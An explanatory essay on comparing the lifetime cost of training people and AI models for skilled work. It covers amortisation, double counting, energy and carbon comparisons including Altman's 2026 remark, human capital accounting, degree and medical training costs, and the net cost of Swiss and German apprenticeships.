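# Comparing the Lifetime Cost of Training People and AI Systems for Skilled Work

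## What is being compared, and on what terms

The lifetime cost of a skill is the cost of creating it plus the cost of using it for as long as it stays worth using. Governments have long worked this out for people when deciding how much schooling to pay for. Employers do so more roughly when choosing between training an apprentice and hiring someone who already knows the trade. The same question now applies to AI models, which are programs, such as those behind ChatGPT, that acquire their abilities by training on very large amounts of data. Companies use models to draft text, write software and process invoices, so a manager can often buy the same work from a person or from a software company.

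In principle, people and AI systems have the same cost structure. Someone pays a training cost once, before any useful work is done, and each piece of work then has a marginal cost, the extra cost of doing one more. A nurse's training cost includes teaching and forgone earnings, the pay a learner gives up while studying. The marginal cost is mostly the nurse's time. A model's developer pays at the start for researchers, data and compute (the computing capacity used to train and run a model). The marginal cost is mainly the compute for inference, which means running the finished model to do work.

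A nurse's training supports one person's work for decades. A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for, but the model loses most of its market value within a year or so. Neither training cost is very informative until it is spread over the work it yields, which accountants call amortisation.

### Turning a one-time cost into an hourly one

Economists call a person's acquired skills and knowledge human capital because, like an asset, they require spending first and bring in income over many years. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because it can earn interest in the meantime, so comparing the spending with the income requires converting both to present values. At an interest rate r, a payment of A that arrives in t years has a present value of A / (1 + r)^t.

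Now suppose a skill costs K on the day its owner starts work, and lasts T years. The fair annual charge A is the level payment whose present values, added up over all T years, come to exactly K:

K = A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)^2 + … + A/(1 + r)^T = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

Solving for A gives the annuity formula, the same one a bank uses to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage:

annual charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

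In an invented case, training costs $300,000, the interest rate is 5% and the career lasts 40 years. The top of the fraction is $15,000 and the bottom is 0.858, so the charge is about $17,500 a year. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is $9.71 an hour. The hourly charge is this small because the cost is spread over 72,000 hours.

The hourly charge depends mostly on how long the skill lasts. If the same skill lasted only ten years, the charge would be about $21.60 an hour, and if it lasted one year, $175. The interest rate matters less. Over 40 years, the charge is about $17 an hour at 10% interest and $4.17 at zero.

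One detail trips people up. K is the value of the training on the day work begins, and money that someone spent years earlier has to grow at the interest rate until then. If the $300,000 went out as $75,000 at the end of each of four years, K is really about $323,000 and the hourly charge $10.47. (The formula also assumes full-time work in every year. Someone who works half those hours carries twice the charge in each of them.)

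A model's cost is most naturally measured per task. The full cost per task is the annual charge divided by the number of tasks done in a year, plus the marginal cost of one task. The same formula works for a person, which makes a comparison possible, provided that "task" means the same thing for both.

### Choosing a unit, a viewpoint and a boundary

The best unit of comparison is the accepted task, meaning a piece of work that has passed whatever check its user requires. Hours don't work because a model's hour isn't comparable to a person's. Queries and words, which software companies bill by, miss part of the cost because people often ask a model several times and keep one result. If a user discards four of every five drafts, the cost of one accepted page includes all five drafts and the time spent reading them.

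The cost of training depends on whose costs are counted. For example, a student might pay $10,000 a year for a course that costs the college $25,000 a year to teach. The state covers the gap, and the student gives up a job paying $30,000 a year. Leaving taxes aside, the student's cost is $40,000 a year and the state's is $15,000. Society's cost is $55,000, which is $25,000 of teaching plus $30,000 of lost work. That total leaves out tuition because it only transfers money from the student to the college. The employer who later hires the graduate pays none of this. All four figures are correct, so quoting one without saying whose cost it is can cause a needless argument.

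The comparison also needs a strict boundary between the costs it includes and those it leaves out. A useful test is whether a cost would change if the decision went the other way. Money that is already spent, or that someone will spend regardless, is irrelevant to the choice.

| Decision | Costs it can still avoid | Costs already spent, or due anyway |
|---|---|---|
| An employer fills one post | Wage, payroll taxes, recruiting, the firm's own training | The applicant's schooling; the training of any model on the market |
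| A state or college trains one more cohort | Teaching, the students' forgone earnings | The students' upbringing and earlier schooling |
| A developer builds one more model | Experiments, data, staff time, the compute for training | Earlier models, and past research that carries over |
| A customer sends one more task to a model | The AI bill, and the time someone spends checking | The model's training |

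An employer who picks a model over a graduate does not save the cost of the graduate's degree, which belongs in a different row of the table. If thousands of employers make the same choice for years, fewer students will enrol, and the cost of schooling becomes avoidable. The question is then about cohorts, and the comparison should include that cost. A fair number of disputes about whether AI is cheaper arise because one party is using the first row of the table and the other is using the second.

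### Price against price, or resources against resources

Adding the $9.71 schooling charge to a graduate's wage of, say, $40 an hour counts part of the charge twice, because the wage already includes some of it. People study partly because trained work pays more, and the extra pay lets them recover what they spent. Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964), which gave the subject much of its theory, reported that people who had studied earned a substantial rate of return on their education in the form of higher income.

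Suppose an otherwise similar worker without the training earns $28 an hour. The graduate's wage premium, the extra pay of trained workers over similar untrained ones, is then $12, which covers the $9.71 of training. The cost of the graduate's hour can correctly be stated either as its price, the $40 an employer pays, or as its resource cost, which is $37.71. The resource cost consists of $28 of ordinary labour that society would have had anyway and the $9.71 of training that turned it into skilled labour. Adding the $9.71 to the $40 price, for a total of $49.71, would count the training twice.

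Where the state paid for much of the schooling, a trained worker's wage need repay only the learner's share of the cost. The state's share should not simply be added to that wage. For a single hire, the state has already spent the money, whoever gets the job. For a new cohort, the comparison should start from the untrained wage and add the whole cost of training.

The same rule holds for models. Suppose a customer pays 50 cents for a task, and the inference costs the developer 20 cents. The other 30 cents goes towards training, research, salaries and perhaps profit. The task therefore costs the customer 50 cents, and it costs the developer 20 cents plus a share of the training cost. A customer who adds a share of the training cost to the 50 cents counts that share twice.

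Prices can also be below cost. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) warned in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* that OpenAI might be heavily subsidizing its prices to attract users, and that those prices could rise. Today's price is still the right figure for a buyer deciding today, but not for estimating what AI work costs society.

The researchers' own cost comparison sets price against price. At 300 words an hour and the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, a person costs $12.08 to write a 500-word page, compared with about 8 cents at the highest rate on OpenAI's list in May 2024. That makes the person about 150 times as expensive. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison leaves out any difference in quality. It also leaves out the time spent checking the page, but it doesn't count training costs twice for either side.

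A less obvious mistake is to compare a worker's wage with only the compute cost of a model's answer. Nothing is counted twice, but the wage includes a return on the worker's training while the compute cost includes nothing for training the model, so the model looks cheaper than it is.

### Altman's remark about energy

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made such a comparison on 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, at an event The Indian Express hosted around the India AI Impact Summit. Asked about the energy each ChatGPT query uses, he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting about twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also included the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*).

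Twenty years of food at 2,500 kilocalories a day is about 18 million kilocalories, or 21 megawatt-hours (MWh). This is a slight overestimate, because small children eat less.

For the model, the best public figure comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches AI development. It estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. It started from 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips at a peak draw of 700 watts each, added the power for other hardware and cooling, and scaled the result down because chips draw about three quarters of their peak power on average. By these figures, the training run used as much energy as nearly 15,000 people get from food by the age of twenty.

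The 15,000 figure is rough, because Epoch's inputs rest on public statements by xAI that are often vague. Epoch estimates the same model's training emissions at 154,000 tonnes of CO2, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates 72,816. Newer runs are probably bigger. As of September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimated that the power used to train a leading model roughly doubles every year. The final training run, which produces the released model, also follows many experiments and failed attempts that take several times as much compute.

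The estimate for a person depends just as much on what is counted. Food is a small part of the energy that a person in a rich country uses. Ren and colleagues estimate total primary energy use in the United States at 88,200 kilowatt-hours per person per year, or about 1,760 MWh over twenty years. Using that total lowers the ratio from 15,000 people to about 175, with no change in the energy counted for Grok. The ratio rises to perhaps 500 if one also counts the fuel burned to generate Grok's electricity, since a gas turbine wastes more than half of the energy in its fuel.

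Several people objected to the remark itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) quoted Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, who did not want to see technology equated with human beings. The comparison can also be challenged on accounting grounds. A child eats just as much whether or not they become an accountant, so food fails the avoidable-cost test in every row of the table. Training one more accountant does add the energy that lecture halls and laboratories use, but this is far less than the food energy.

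Another objection is that models learn from human writing, so if a hundred thousand years of human trial and error count toward a person's training, they also count toward a model's, along with the schooling of everyone who wrote the text. Training one more model on existing text takes no further work from its writers, just as raising one more child takes no further evolution. Both the evolution and the writing should therefore be left out, which removes the most striking part of Altman's comparison.

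According to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient*, Altman's actual complaint was that critics compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer a single question. The complaint is fair, and it is another form of the double-counting rule. If one side of a comparison includes its training, the other should too, and each should spread it over a lifetime of work.

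Spread over a career of 72,000 hours, the 21 MWh of food for a person's upbringing comes to about 295 watt-hours (Wh) per hour worked. The body burns about another 120 Wh during that hour, for a total of about 415 Wh. Ostrovsky's figure for a short question to a free chatbot is about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An hour of a person's work, including upbringing, therefore uses about as much energy as 700 short chatbot answers.

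Altman preferred to leave out training for both people and AI and compare the energy each uses per answer afterwards. He thought AI had "probably" already caught up on that measure. Published figures support this for short answers. Altman had earlier given 0.34 Wh for a ChatGPT query, and Google's engineers measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). A resting body uses 0.24 Wh in about seven seconds, whether or not the person is answering a question, and few people can read a question and write a reply in that time. Agents, which are models that work through long jobs in many steps, use far more energy than chatbots, so the result does not apply to a day's programming.

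### Carbon per page

Researchers had already made such comparisons using carbon instead of energy, and their results differ so widely that they are good practice in checking what each comparison includes and leaves out.

In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared emissions per page of text. For ChatGPT, they divided the 552 tonnes of CO2 from training its underlying model by 300 million queries, assuming that OpenAI retrained it monthly and served ten million queries a day. This gave 1.84 grams per query, and running the query added 0.38 grams. For a human writer, they took an American's entire yearly footprint of 15 tonnes, or 1.7 kilograms an hour, and counted the roughly 50 minutes needed to write a 250-word page at 300 words an hour, which gave 1,400 grams. Across two models and writers in the United States and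 India, they concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page.

Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development*, found the opposite for programming. Code written with a model's help had about 33 times the carbon footprint of code written by hand. They too included the model's training, but for manual coding they counted only a laptop drawing 4 watts.

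Most of the gap comes from what each team counted as part of a human hour. Tomlinson and colleagues also calculated emissions for the laptop alone, at 75 watts, and found 27 grams a page, still many times more than the AI. At 4 watts, the same 50 minutes would emit about 1.4 grams, roughly as much as one query to BLOOM, the other model in their study. So even the comparison of computer power use depends on the wattage assumed for the laptop.

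Stefan Pauliuk, who wrote the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, expected the AI to have the smaller footprint but objected to the method. (LCA is life cycle assessment, the standard technique for adding up a product's environmental effects.) Pauliuk pointed out that a yearly footprint includes holidays and the heating of the writer's home, which writing a page does not cause. People also generate several AI versions and choose one, while the writer's rate of 300 words an hour already allows for corrections. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face told VentureBeat that the work was needed but this direct comparison was flawed, and that the data needed to settle the matter remained proprietary.

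Ren and colleagues, who include three members of the first study's team, answered some of this. They left out training on both sides, including the person's education, "for a fair comparison". They defended the broad human boundary by arguing that an employer rents part of a person's life, and that a salary supports all of that life, not just the calories burned in typing. Yet their headline energy figure counted only household electricity, and on that basis the person used 44 times as much energy as the model. Counting all energy use, the ratio would have been about 860.

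The argument about renting a life is a reasonable one about who should answer for the emissions of someone's working day. It is little help in working out what changes when a firm buys a model, because the writer whom the firm doesn't hire still heats a home. The firm does save some emissions if it closes an office. *MADP* (2026), a study of automated invoice processing, uses a boundary closer to that saving, counting 3.5 kilograms of CO2 per office worker per day for commuting, heating, ventilation, air conditioning and equipment. Over an eight-hour day that is about 0.44 kilograms an hour, a quarter of the figure Tomlinson and colleagues used.

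Figures for AI models have the same weakness. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies that report their emissions, warns that the choice of what to count can by itself change published figures by an order of magnitude. Failed runs and later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) are among the items that people treat differently.

Measuring only energy and carbon also leaves out most of the financial cost. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch assumed, Grok 4's electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million, out of an estimated $490 million for the training run. Most of the rest paid for the use of chips. Counting only a student's twenty years of food likewise leaves out teachers' pay and the student's forgone earnings, which are usually the two largest costs in higher education.

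## Adding up the cost of educating a person

The $300,000 training cost in the earlier example was invented. To find a real figure, we have to decide which spending counts. Economists have two main ways of doing that, and one can give a total several times larger than the other. Abraham and Mallatt's *Measuring Human Capital* also describes a third approach, which relies on indicators such as average years of schooling. These indicators are useful for comparing countries, but they don't give a cost in money.

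### Past spending or future pay

The cost-based method adds up what people spent to create a skill. Theodore Schultz, an American economist, made the case for it around 1960. Schultz counted the pay that students gave up as well as the cost of running schools and colleges, and the lost pay turned out to be more than half the cost of a college education. For someone who studies for n years, the method gives the K that goes into the annuity formula:

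K = (C₁ + F₁)(1 + r)^(n−1) + (C₂ + F₂)(1 + r)^(n−2) + … + (Cₙ + Fₙ)

C is the cost of teaching in each year, F is that year's forgone earnings and r is the interest rate. To get a figure for a whole country, statisticians keep a running stock:

stock this year = (1 − depreciation rate) × stock last year + spending this year

John Kendrick, who estimated such a stock for the United States in the 1970s, also included the cost of raising children to the age of 14, so Altman had a scholarly precedent for counting twenty years of food. But Kendrick was valuing the American population as a national asset, which is a different problem from deciding whether to train one more accountant.

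Dale Jorgenson and Barbara Fraumeni developed the lifetime-income method in the 1980s. They valued a person's skills roughly as an investor values a bond, by what it will pay out:

V(a) = w(a) + s(a) × V(a + 1) × (1 + g) / (1 + r)

V(a) is the value at age a, and w(a) is a year's expected pay for someone of that age, sex and education, allowing for the chance of being out of work. s(a) is the chance of surviving to the next birthday, and g is the expected growth in real pay. V is zero at retirement, so the calculation starts there and works back one year at a time.

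The graduate in the earlier example earns $40 an hour for 1,800 hours a year over 40 years. With 5% interest, no growth in pay and no early deaths, this graduate's lifetime-income value is about $1.24 million. At the untrained wage of $28 an hour, the same person's lifetime-income value would be about $865,000. The training therefore adds about $371,000, which is $71,000 more than its $300,000 cost.

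Most of the gap between the two methods is therefore untrained labour, which has a value although no school paid for it. Jorgenson and Fraumeni also put a value on time outside paid work, which raised their totals further. The lifetime-income figure is very sensitive to the interest rate. At 2%, the figure for the same graduate is $1.97 million. The OECD's *What are the earnings advantages to education?* raised its rate from 2% to 3.75%, which cut the net lifetime gain from a degree by at least a third for men in every country with data.

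The cost-based figure is the right one for a comparison with AI. Lifetime income measures the value of a worker's labour, so its counterpart is the revenue a model will bring in, not the model's development cost.

### Education in the national accounts

Official statisticians use both methods. Britain's Office for National Statistics has published yearly estimates of the country's human capital for more than a decade. The United Nations' *Guide on Measuring Human Capital* cites some studies that found human capital to be the largest part of the total capital stock in advanced economies. This ranking depends heavily on the method, because only the lifetime-income total includes untrained labour.

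Neither kind of estimate enters GDP. Countries compile GDP under the System of National Accounts (SNA). The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new version in March 2025, but its basic theory is still that of the 2008 version, according to UN SIAP's *Introduction to the 2025 System of National Accounts (2025 SNA)* (2026), a course outline from the UN's statistics training institute for Asia and the Pacific. Under that theory, spending on schools counts as consumption, something a country uses up within the year, and so does a government's spending to train a nurse. Software counts as investment, and this includes AI models, so a company that trains one records an asset.

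Statisticians did discuss changing this. A United Nations expert group recommended extended accounts for human capital outside the core system, with cost-based measures of education and income-based measures of the stock. The 2025 structure allows for such accounts. ESRI, the research institute of Japan's Cabinet Office, describes "thematic and extended accounts" alongside an integrated core. But countries need not compile them. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statisticians Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics Papers* (2024) calls it a shame that the draft chapter on well-being made no formal recommendation on human capital. In practice, anyone who wants a figure for what it costs to train a nurse or an engineer has to build it from separate parts.

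### What goes into the total, and who pays

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes most of the comparable numbers in a yearly report. The figures below come from the 2025 edition, which uses spending data from 2022. *Education at a Glance 2026* (2026) came out in September and is a better source of inputs for real decisions.

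**Public spending.** Taxpayers pay the largest share of education costs in most countries. In its country note on the United States, the OECD (2025) put government spending at $14,046 a year per tertiary (post-secondary) student, compared with an OECD average of $15,102. These figures include research, so they overstate the cost of teaching. In Denmark and Sweden, research takes about half of all tertiary spending, according to the OECD's *How is tertiary education financed?*. Colleges also face little market pressure to limit spending, and the OECD's *What do we know about the cost of higher education?* warns that costs in the sector tend to follow the money available. Spending per student may therefore be well above the minimum needed to teach one.

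Fees for a bachelor's student average $9,596 a year at American public colleges and $34,041 at private ones, before grants. They help fund the college spending already counted in the total, so adding them would count the same money twice. It isn't always clear who ends up paying them. According to the OECD, 93% of students in England take out government-backed loans, which they repay only once their income passes a threshold, and average debt at graduation exceeds $68,000. The state covers whatever graduates never repay.

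Learners bear most of the cost of forgone earnings, and the state loses the tax on the missing pay. Schleicher, who directs the OECD's education work, points out that forgone earnings can be a major factor even in countries such as Finland, Norway and Türkiye, where students pay little in fees. People leave this cost out more often than any other because nobody is billed for it.

**Dropouts.** Some students use up teaching and working time without ever qualifying. If a share p of students finish, and each dropout runs up a fraction f of the full cost before leaving, then

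cost per graduate = K × (1 + f × (1 − p) / p)

The OECD's *Educational attainment at an all time high* (2025) reports that only 43% of bachelor's students graduate on time. Many of the rest are just slow. FE News, a British education news site, gives the share who finish on time or shortly after as 59% across the OECD and about 80% in the United Kingdom. If dropouts leave halfway through, the cost per graduate is 35% higher than K at the first rate and 12.5% higher at the second. Students, families and taxpayers each lose what they put in. (A dropout does learn something, so charging all of this to the graduates is a little harsh.)

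When people qualify and then leave the occupation, the cost of their training is spread over fewer years of work. How much is lost depends on the viewpoint. If a British doctor moves to Australia, British taxpayers lose the training they paid for, but the world does not. If the doctor instead joins a drug company, the hospital loses a doctor and the company gains much of the skill.

### A bachelor's graduate in the United States

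American governments provide 38.7% of college spending, so $14,046 of public money implies total spending of about $36,300 per student a year. Another 23% comes from private sources other than households, such as donors and businesses. This example assumes forgone earnings of $30,000 a year, roughly the pay from a full-time job at $15 an hour.

| One student, one year | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
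| Government spending on colleges | $14,046 | Taxpayers |
| Household payments, mainly fees | about $13,900 | Students and families, partly out of public grants and loans |
| Other private money | about $8,350 | Donors, businesses, foundations, customers of college services |
| Forgone earnings | $30,000 (assumed) | The student, and the state through lost tax |
| Total | about $66,300 | |

Four such years cost about $265,000, or $286,000 by graduation with 5% interest. Repaying that at the same rate over 40 years of work, at 1,800 hours a year, takes $9.25 an hour. Each extra $10,000 a year of forgone earnings would add about $1.40 an hour.

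The cost to a student at a public college is about $39,600 a year before grants, and three quarters of that is lost pay.

The $36,300 is a rough guide to the cost of a bachelor's degree because it is an average over all tertiary students, including doctoral students, who probably cost more than undergraduates, and students on two-year courses, who probably cost less. It also includes research and some of the cost of housing and food, which students would need anyway.

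The next table adds the dropouts and changes the interest rate. The OECD used 2% and 8% as the ends of its own range.

| Charge per hour worked | 2% | 5% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every student finishes | $5.55 | $9.25 | $13.92 |
| 80% finish (as in the UK) | $6.24 | $10.41 | $15.66 |
| 59% finish (OECD average) | $7.48 | $12.47 | $18.76 |

The interest rate affects the charge more than the dropout rate does. Raising the interest rate from 2% to 8% multiplies the charge by 2.5, while raising the dropout rate from zero to the OECD average increases it by about a third. The 59% row is also too pessimistic, because some of the students counted as dropouts will graduate later.

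### A doctor in Britain

A history degree can lead to many jobs, so it's hard to say when its owner has stopped using it. Medical training is easier to trace. *Unit Costs of Health and Social Care 2024 Manual* (Jones, Weatherly and colleagues, 2025) gives the cost of training a doctor to each grade. (The University of Kent's *Unit Costs 2022-2027* programme has since issued a 2025 edition.) Health economists use the manual to compare ways of staffing a service. It includes training costs because replacing nurses with doctors, or the reverse, also changes how many of each the country has to train.

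| | Leaving medical school | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition | £51,014 | £51,014 |
| Living expenses or lost production | £73,063 | £73,063 |
| Clinical placements | £180,277 | £180,277 |
| Postgraduate placement fees | – | £66,018 |
| Salary during training, and postgraduate centres | – | £289,137 |
| Total | £304,355 | £659,509 |
| Annual charge in the manual | £24,988 | £75,632 |

A consultant is a fully trained senior hospital doctor. Students and their families bear the costs in the first two rows, at least at first, and the health service pays for nearly everything else.

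For the salary row, Jones and colleagues assume that 60% or 100% of a junior doctor's salary, depending on seniority, is a cost of training for the next grade. The consultant's total is probably too high, because junior doctors also treat many patients.

The manual gives an expected working life of 22 years for doctors and 19 years for social workers, both much shorter than the 40 years between a typical graduation and retirement. These estimates use the 2001 census and, where possible, a 2017/18 labour survey, so they may well be out of date.

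The manual's £659,509 total for a consultant is probably a value on the first day of medical school, while the annual charge of £75,632 starts when the doctor becomes a consultant, roughly 16 years later. The manual's figure for a nurse's tuition supports this reading, since three yearly fees of £9,250, discounted to the first day of the course, come to exactly the published £26,822. With 16 years of interest at the manual's 3.5% discount rate, £659,509 becomes £1.14 million, and spreading that over 22 years gives £75,400 a year, almost exactly the published charge. Spreading the £659,509 directly over 22 years gives only about £43,500 a year, which understates a consultant's annual cost by more than 40%.

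At 1,800 hours a year, the charge is £42 an hour for a consultant and £14 for a new doctor. The table below shows how the consultant's annual charge changes with the length of the working life and the discount rate, with the £1.14 million held fixed.

| Years worked as a consultant | 2% | 3.5% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | £46,000 | £57,000 | £98,000 |
| 22 | £65,000 | £75,000 | £112,000 |
| 10 | £127,000 | £138,000 | £170,000 |

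If consultants left after ten years on average, each year of their work would cost £138,000 in training alone, nearly twice the figure for 22 years. Keeping them for 35 years instead of 22 would save about £18,000 a year each. The table understates the effect of the discount rate, because a higher rate also adds more interest during the years of training.

Some of the manual's other figures are less consistent. Nurses and physiotherapists have the same total investment, £72,487, and almost the same working life, 24 and 24.3 years respectively, but the annual charge is £9,525 for a nurse and £5,932 for a physiotherapist. Those inputs can't explain the difference. Perhaps nurses take more career breaks, which would delay the repayment, or one of the figures may be a mistake. It would be unwise to base a comparison on the nurse's charge without checking it.

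Adding these charges to the cost of a doctor's time also counts part of the training twice. PSSRU's *Hospital based health care staff*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the manual, tells readers to divide the annual charge by working hours and add the result to the cost of an hour's work. That cost includes the doctor's salary, which already repays some of the £124,000 of tuition and living costs that the learner bore.

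### Should work carry the whole cost?

Becoming more productive is only one reason people go to college. Many enjoy it, and Hillman (2025) notes in *Higher education and its benefits at all-time high across OECD countries* that graduates tend to have better health and take more part in civic life. If a degree is partly a pleasure and partly a preparation for citizenship, then counting its full cost as a cost of work makes human labour look more expensive than it is. CUSP's *Valuing Knowledge* also criticises human capital accounting for quickly reducing knowledge to formal qualifications, which leaves out skills people pick up informally.

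This objection is clearly right about school. American governments spend $14,603 a year on each pupil, or about $190,000 over thirteen years. They would spend it whatever jobs the pupils later took, so neither total above includes this spending.

The same avoidable-cost test works for later training. The share to charge to work is the share that would disappear if the work did. Almost all of a doctor's training would, since people do clinical placements in order to practise medicine. Many history students would probably enrol anyway, so their teaching and lost pay would not be a saving if software took over the jobs that history graduates do. No one knows the exact share, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. Charging only half of the American degree to work would lower the hourly cost by $4.63, which is a little over a tenth of a $40 wage and less than the effect of moving the interest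 rate from 2% to 8%.

A stronger version of the objection is that a degree may not teach much that employers use. In a 1973 model, the economist Michael Spence showed that employers could reasonably pay graduates more even if college taught them nothing, because a degree would still be a sign of ability if able people found it easier to get.

Some evidence suggests that employers pay for skills as well as certificates. The OECD found that among workers with tertiary degrees, those with high numeracy scores earn 40% more than those with low scores. Among workers who stopped after secondary school, the gap is 31%. These gaps don't show where workers learned their skills, though, and some graduates may have been just as good with numbers before college.

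Even if Spence's model described most degrees, they would cost no less. Students would receive the same teaching and give up the same years of work, but gain less skill. The model does suggest that employers could find able people more cheaply, perhaps with a good test. If they did, the cost of supplying a new accountant would fall to the price of the test plus whatever training the job needs. As long as they require a degree, the cost of supplying each new accountant includes the full cost of the degree. Doctors can't practise without a medical degree, so its full cost still applies in medicine.

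## Adding up the cost of learning on the job

Apprentices are beginners who work for an employer for several years and usually attend a vocational school for part of the week. Like junior doctors, they learn and do useful work at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of their pay is a training cost. The usual solution is to ask employers what their apprentices cost and what they produce, a method that Muehlemann and Pfeifer (2023), in *Evaluating apprenticeship training programs for firms*, trace to researchers in Germany in the 1970s.

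### The net cost of an apprentice

For an employer, the cost of an apprentice in a given year is

net cost = pay + trainers' time + materials and fees − value of the apprentice's work

The last term is the hard one. The surveys value the work at what the firm would have paid someone else to do it:

value of work = (hours on simple tasks × unskilled wage) + (hours on skilled tasks × p × skilled wage)

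Here p is the apprentice's output on skilled tasks as a share of a trained worker's output. If an apprentice electrician needs two hours to wire what a trained one wires in one, p is 50%, and each hour the apprentice spends on such work is valued at half a trained electrician's hourly pay.

The avoidable-cost test settles how to treat most of the awkward items. Cable that an apprentice installs for a customer is not a training cost, because a trained electrician would have used it too. An hour that a trainer spends with an apprentice costs only the other work the trainer would have done in that time. Mistakes are harder to count. A slow or clumsy apprentice has a low p, but neither of the two large surveys has a separate line for a ruined part or a lost customer, so those costs appear only if managers allow for them in their estimates.

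*Lohnt sich die Ausbildung von Lernenden?* ("Is it worth training apprentices?"; Gehret, Kuhn and Schweri, 2025) applied this method to 6,686 Swiss firms for the training year 2022/23. The table gives the averages for four-year apprenticeships, such as those for electricians, joiners and IT specialists. A Swiss franc was worth almost exactly one euro in 2022.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
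|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median monthly pay (francs) | 650 | 800 | 1,050 | 1,350 |
| Trainers' time (hours a week) | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Output on skilled tasks (p) | 31% | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Cost for the year | 26,300 | 27,090 | 29,850 | 32,670 |
| Value of the apprentice's work | 21,650 | 27,160 | 37,600 | 46,990 |
| Gain or loss for the year | −4,650 | +70 | +7,750 | +14,330 |
| Running total | −4,650 | −4,580 | +3,170 | +17,500 |

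An apprentice's pay more than doubles over the four years, so the firm's cost rises every year. The value of the work rises faster, because apprentices get better at skilled tasks and spend more of their time on them (44% in the first year, 74% in the fourth). The firm recovers its first-year loss partway through the third year, and about four fifths of the final gain comes in the fourth. If an apprentice quits after two years, the firm loses about 4,600 francs.

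### Why German firms lose money and Swiss firms don't

In Germany, the average firm has not recovered the cost of training an apprentice by the time the training ends. The Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB, 2026) surveyed 3,207 training firms between June 2023 and September 2024, asking each about one occupation. On average, an apprentice cost €26,210 a year and did work worth €18,124, leaving a net cost of €8,086. In three-year apprenticeships, the net cost fell from €11,818 in the first year to €3,534 in the third and totaled about €23,000.

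Costs vary widely around both countries' averages. About 26% of German apprentices made money for their firm, while 16% cost it more than €20,000 a year. Firms with a separate training workshop, where apprentices practise away from production, had twice the net cost of firms without one. In Switzerland, about 71% of apprenticeships brought the firm a gain. Gehret and colleagues report large gains from training electricians and clear losses from training polymechanics, who make and maintain precision parts. IT apprentices, who cost firms money in some earlier surveys, now roughly break even.

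Gehret and colleagues converted the German results to francs to compare the two countries:

| Francs per apprentice per year | Germany | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice's pay | 15,732 | 13,923 |
| Trainers' time | 6,440 | 11,847 |
| Materials, fees and other costs | 3,913 | 2,214 |
| Value of simple tasks | 7,011 | 12,002 |
| Value of skilled tasks | 10,600 | 20,237 |
| Grants and other income | 426 | 287 |
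| Gain or loss | −8,047 | +4,542 |

The Swiss firms spend slightly more, so the whole difference in net cost comes from the apprentices' work, which is worth about 14,500 francs a year more in Switzerland. Swiss apprentices spend less time on exercises and more on work the firm can use. Swiss wages are also higher, so the same hour of work is worth more. Dionisius, Muehlemann and colleagues had earlier matched similar firms in the two countries and calculated what each would have spent with the other country's wages, rules and division of tasks. They traced much of the gap to the productive work that Swiss firms give apprentices.

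These numbers are based on managers' estimates, and the split between simple and skilled work is less reliable than the total. The Swiss survey for 2016/17 asked about "simple" and "difficult" tasks, while the latest one asked about the tasks of unskilled and skilled workers. After the change, the share of time that final-year apprentices on three-year courses reportedly spent on skilled tasks rose from 45% to 66%, but the total value of their work hardly changed. The surveys also measure costs only at firms that chose to train, and firms that have never taken an apprentice would probably do worse than these averages.

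### Who pays for a skill that can leave

Becker's theory makes the German losses look odd. He distinguished general training, which is useful to many employers, from firm-specific training, which is useful only to the firm that provides it. Suppose training raises a worker's output from €25 to €30 an hour. If the skill is general, rivals will pay up to €30 for it, so the firm that did the training must match that or lose the worker. It gets nothing back, so it won't pay for the training. The worker pays instead, by accepting low wages while learning. If the skill is specific, such as knowing a firm's own machines, rivals will still offer only €25. The firm can then pay €27 and keep €3 an hour to recover its costs.

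Most apprentices learn general skills, and Switzerland fits fairly well with the theory that workers pay for such training by accepting lower wages. Suppose a Swiss apprentice could instead have taken an unskilled job that cost the employer 45,000 francs a year, including payroll charges. The average apprentice costs 13,923 francs in pay and charges, and so gives up about 31,000. Because of this low pay, the firm gains about 4,500 francs a year from the training. Subtracting that gain leaves a cost to society of roughly 27,000 francs a year, not counting the vocational school.

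Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained in the late 1990s why some firms pay for general training anyway. Write f(s) for the output of a worker with s units of training, w(s) for the wage and c(s) for the cost of the training. The firm's profit is

f(s) − w(s) − c(s)

In Becker's competitive market, each extra unit of training raises the wage by as much as it raises output. The gap between output and the wage never widens, so the firm does best by providing no training. But if output rises by €5 an hour and the wage by only €3, the firm earns an extra €2 for every hour the worker stays, and some training is worth paying for. The wage can rise less than output because other employers can't easily see how good the worker is, because changing jobs is costly, or because collective agreements often hold skilled pay down relative to unskilled pay.

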